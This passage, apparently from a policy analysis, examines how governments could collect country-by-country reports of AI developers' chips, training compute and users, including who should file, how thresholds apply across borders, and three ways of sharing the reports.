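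The main table uses two location rules, so its rows cannot be read like those of a tax report. A tax office is suspicious of a row with a large profit and almost no staff because both figures follow the company's tax residence. In the main table, a row with 20 million users and no chips, like E's, is normal, since a data centre can serve people in another country. Officials can use the rows to see which countries depend on others, but not to identify developers that may have misreported.

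Existing rules would produce little of this table. Suppose that A is the United States, B is Malaysia, C is France, D is the Netherlands and E is Germany. The developer would not have to report the location of its 100,000 American chips to anyone. If the chips in Malaysia arrived after 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security would have seen a licence application, because the cloud company is French. Malaysia's planned law would count those chips and might also identify the developer. The Straits Times reports that the trade minister said his ministry would collect customer information under the new requirements.

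The Dutch site would appear in the EU's energy database, but only as electricity use. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, 20,000 chips would use up to 263 gigawatt-hours a year. The EU's AI Office could ask for the training run's total FLOP but would not learn how the developer had divided it between the United States and Malaysia. The developer would have 27.5 million users in the Netherlands and Germany, well below the 45 million at which the EU can require user counts for each member state.

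### One filer for each chip

Suppose the cloud company in C also has to file. It reports the 50,000 chips it rents out, the developer reports all 150,000 it uses, and an official who adds the two reports gets 200,000. A's figure stays at 100,000, but B's doubles to 60,000 and D's to 40,000, so A's share of the total drops from two-thirds to half. If the building's landlord in B also filed, B's total would be 90,000, three times the true number.

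The US chip rule would produce duplicates if officials used it to count chips. According to WilmerHale, the licence requirement applies to anyone who possesses the chips or is responsible for them, including a data centre operator that had no part in importing them. This makes sense for a restriction, because no company can avoid responsibility by pointing to another in the chain, but a count needs one filer for each chip.

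The cloud company would have some advantages as the filer, because it already has the billing records and has less reason than the developer to understate the developer's computing. But the cloud company in C would see only its own chips, which did a quarter of the training run. Heim and colleagues also argue that an AI company should not be able to escape oversight by classing its computing as internal. In the example, nobody rents the 100,000 chips in A, so a system that relied on cloud providers to report on their customers would miss two-thirds of the developer's capacity.

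The developer's ultimate parent is therefore the better filer, since only it has records of everything. The cloud company can confirm its part by reporting to the same office that it billed the developer for 10.95 million chip-days in B. That total should equal the 2.5 million behind the training figure plus the 8.45 million in the next column. Officials would compare the two reports and never add them together.

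Each partner in a joint venture should report the chips it has reserved, whatever its ownership share. If the developer and a partner each own half of a site with 40,000 chips, but the developer has reserved 30,000 of them, the developer should enter 30,000 and the partner the other 10,000. Splitting the chips by ownership would also give the right total, but it would credit the partner with 10,000 chips that the developer has reserved.

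Developers' reports do not give a country the total number of AI chips within its borders, because many of the companies that use the chips are not developers. A government that wants that total has to collect it from cloud companies and other owners, and keep it separate from the developers' reports.

### A training run in two countries

The developer's large training run used 75,000 chips in A and 25,000 in B for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip could perform 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at its peak, which is the H100's 16-bit speed rounded up. On average the chips reached 40% of that. The calculation for each country is:

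FLOP = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

- A: 75,000 × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2.592 × 10²⁶
- B: 25,000 × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 0.864 × 10²⁶

The total is about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well above the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law. But if each country applied that threshold only to chips within its borders, A would receive a report and B would not. If the developer had instead split the same run across four countries, with 25,000 chips in each, no country would have received a report.

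Whether B's part passes the threshold also depends on what officials measure. The 25,000 chips ran for 60 million chip-hours, which would be 2.16 × 10²⁶ FLOP at peak speed. An authority with only the chip-hours would think the run might be more than twice the threshold. At 46.3% utilisation instead of 40%, B's part would reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

Developers can split capacity in the same way. The US rule on rented computing has a threshold of 12 million TPP, or 757 H100s. If each country separately applied that threshold to its own reports, a developer could keep 757 H100s in each of 100 countries, 75,700 in all, without filing anything.

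The wording of a threshold matters as well as its scope. If fast links connect the two sites, the 100,000 chips in the training run form a single cluster with a peak of exactly 10²⁰ operations a second, using the H100's rounded peak speed. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) describes the US proposal as covering clusters capable of at least 10²⁰, which would include this one. The proposal itself covered only clusters above 10²⁰, which would exclude it. With the H100's exact peak speed, the total is 9.9 × 10¹⁹, and the cluster is below the threshold under either wording.

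A threshold should therefore apply to the whole group of companies and the whole training run, wherever the chips are. Once the developer passes it, the report should include a row for every country, however small the entry. There are precedents for counting across locations. The EU's AI Act counts a model's cumulative training compute regardless of location, and the US chip rule adds up capacity across linked data centres.

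A group-wide threshold works less well when it is a percentage. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49% of new business. If the limit applies to a partner's business as a whole, one of its data centres could still serve only Chinese customers. Country rows would reveal this concentration if they also showed who the customers were.

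### Three ways to collect the reports

B cannot apply a group-wide threshold by itself. It can find out about the 25,000 chips in its territory, but someone has to tell it that the same run used 75,000 more in A. Governments could collect and share the developer's report in three ways.

| | Filing at home, then exchange | Filing in every country | Shared database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest existing example | Tax reports | The fallback for tax reports | EU energy reports |
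| Reports the developer files | One, in A | Four, in A, B, D and E | One |
| Who can see every row | A, and each country that receives the full report | Each country that demands the full report | The body that runs the database |
| Work for governments | Agreements, secure channels, peer reviews | A separate office and form in each country | One system with common rules |
| What E needs | An agreement with A | Some hold over the developer | An access rule that counts users |

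#### Secrecy

Tax offices send each country the whole report because they are looking for mismatches between the rows. If A did the same with the developer's compute report, E would learn how many chips the developer uses in A, B and D, even though E hosts none. The developer would object, and so might the host countries.

A could send each country only its own row and the line of totals. B would learn that it has 30,000 of the 150,000 chips and that the training run in its territory was part of a much larger one, but not how many chips D has. The recipients would lose little, since comparing rows reveals less in a compute report than in a tax report. But if B and D shared their rows, they could subtract their chips from the total and find that A has 100,000.

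If the developer filed in every country, each office could hold only its own row, but B would also have to demand the totals to apply the threshold. If governments didn't trust the developer to report the same totals everywhere, they would probably ask for the whole table, and four offices would each have a copy to protect.

In the EU's energy database, each state sees only the reports from its own territory. Under that rule, B would see only its own part of the training run. That part is below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, so the body in charge of the database would have to tell B that the whole run was above it. E has 40% of the users but no data centre, so it would see no reports unless access depended on users as well as sites.

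#### Cost

The developer's own reporting burden is not a strong reason to prefer one design over another. The Commerce Department's estimate implied about 333 hours per company. At that rate, four separate reports would take about 1,330 hours, or eight months of one person's work, which is little for a developer whose own chips would be worth roughly $3 billion at 2025 prices.

Governments have more to set up. Among 120 countries there are 7,140 possible pairs (120 × 119 ÷ 2), and each pair that exchanges reports needs an agreement that covers both. The OECD has made this easier for tax offices by writing three model agreements, each for a different kind of treaty. A shared database would need 120 connections, one for each country.

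A shared database also makes the form easier to change. According to the law firm Philip Lee, the European Commission's draft rating scheme of March 2026 would amend the 2024 reporting regulation, so one new regulation can change what data centres report throughout the EU. By contrast, the countries that exchange tax reports took almost nine years to settle whether dividends count as profit. Quick revision matters more for compute, because a unit based on the H100 will become less useful as chips change.

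Before choosing a design, A, B, D and E could try the template with a developer that volunteers. In the OECD's voluntary International Compliance Assurance Programme, a multinational and several tax offices assess the company's tax risks together. A similar trial for compute would show, at little cost, where the four countries interpret the same field differently.

#### Access for smaller states

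Exchanging reports favours countries that already have agreements with the developer's home country. Under the tax rules, E would also need its own law on country-by-country reports before it could receive any, according to the OECD's *BEPS Action 13 on Country-by-Country Reporting*. E might therefore have to pass a law for large developers even though it has no large developers.

Local filing would not help E if E had no agreement with A to exchange tax information. Tax Justice Network (2017) notes that the OECD requires such an agreement before a country can demand the report from a local subsidiary. E would then have no right to the report, although it is the country with the least information.

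A compute agreement could drop that restriction and let any country ask for a local report. But a developer can serve 20 million people in E without having an office, server or employee there. E could only threaten to block the service, and its citizens would resent the block and could often get around it with a VPN.

A smaller state that received the report might not be free to use it as it wished. Tax Research UK's *The OECD attaches almost impossible conditions to country by country reporting* (2015) quotes the OECD's ban on taxing by formula. Under a similar condition, E could not claim tax on 40% of the developer's profit on the grounds that 40% of the developer's users live in E. A developer's home country would probably insist on such a condition, and E would then have less reason to join if it mainly wanted tax revenue.

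E could get its row from a shared database without a separate deal with A. The EU can run such a database because its member states are bound by common laws that the Commission can enforce. No worldwide body has that authority over AI developers, and A could refuse to let its companies file with such a body.

Governments could also treat the two halves of the template differently. Chip locations are sensitive, so A could exchange them in confidence with B and D, the other host countries. User counts by country reveal much less, and the EU already requires its largest online services to publish them. If A required the developer to publish its user column, E could read its own figure of 20 million users without an agreement, a secure channel or a law of its own.
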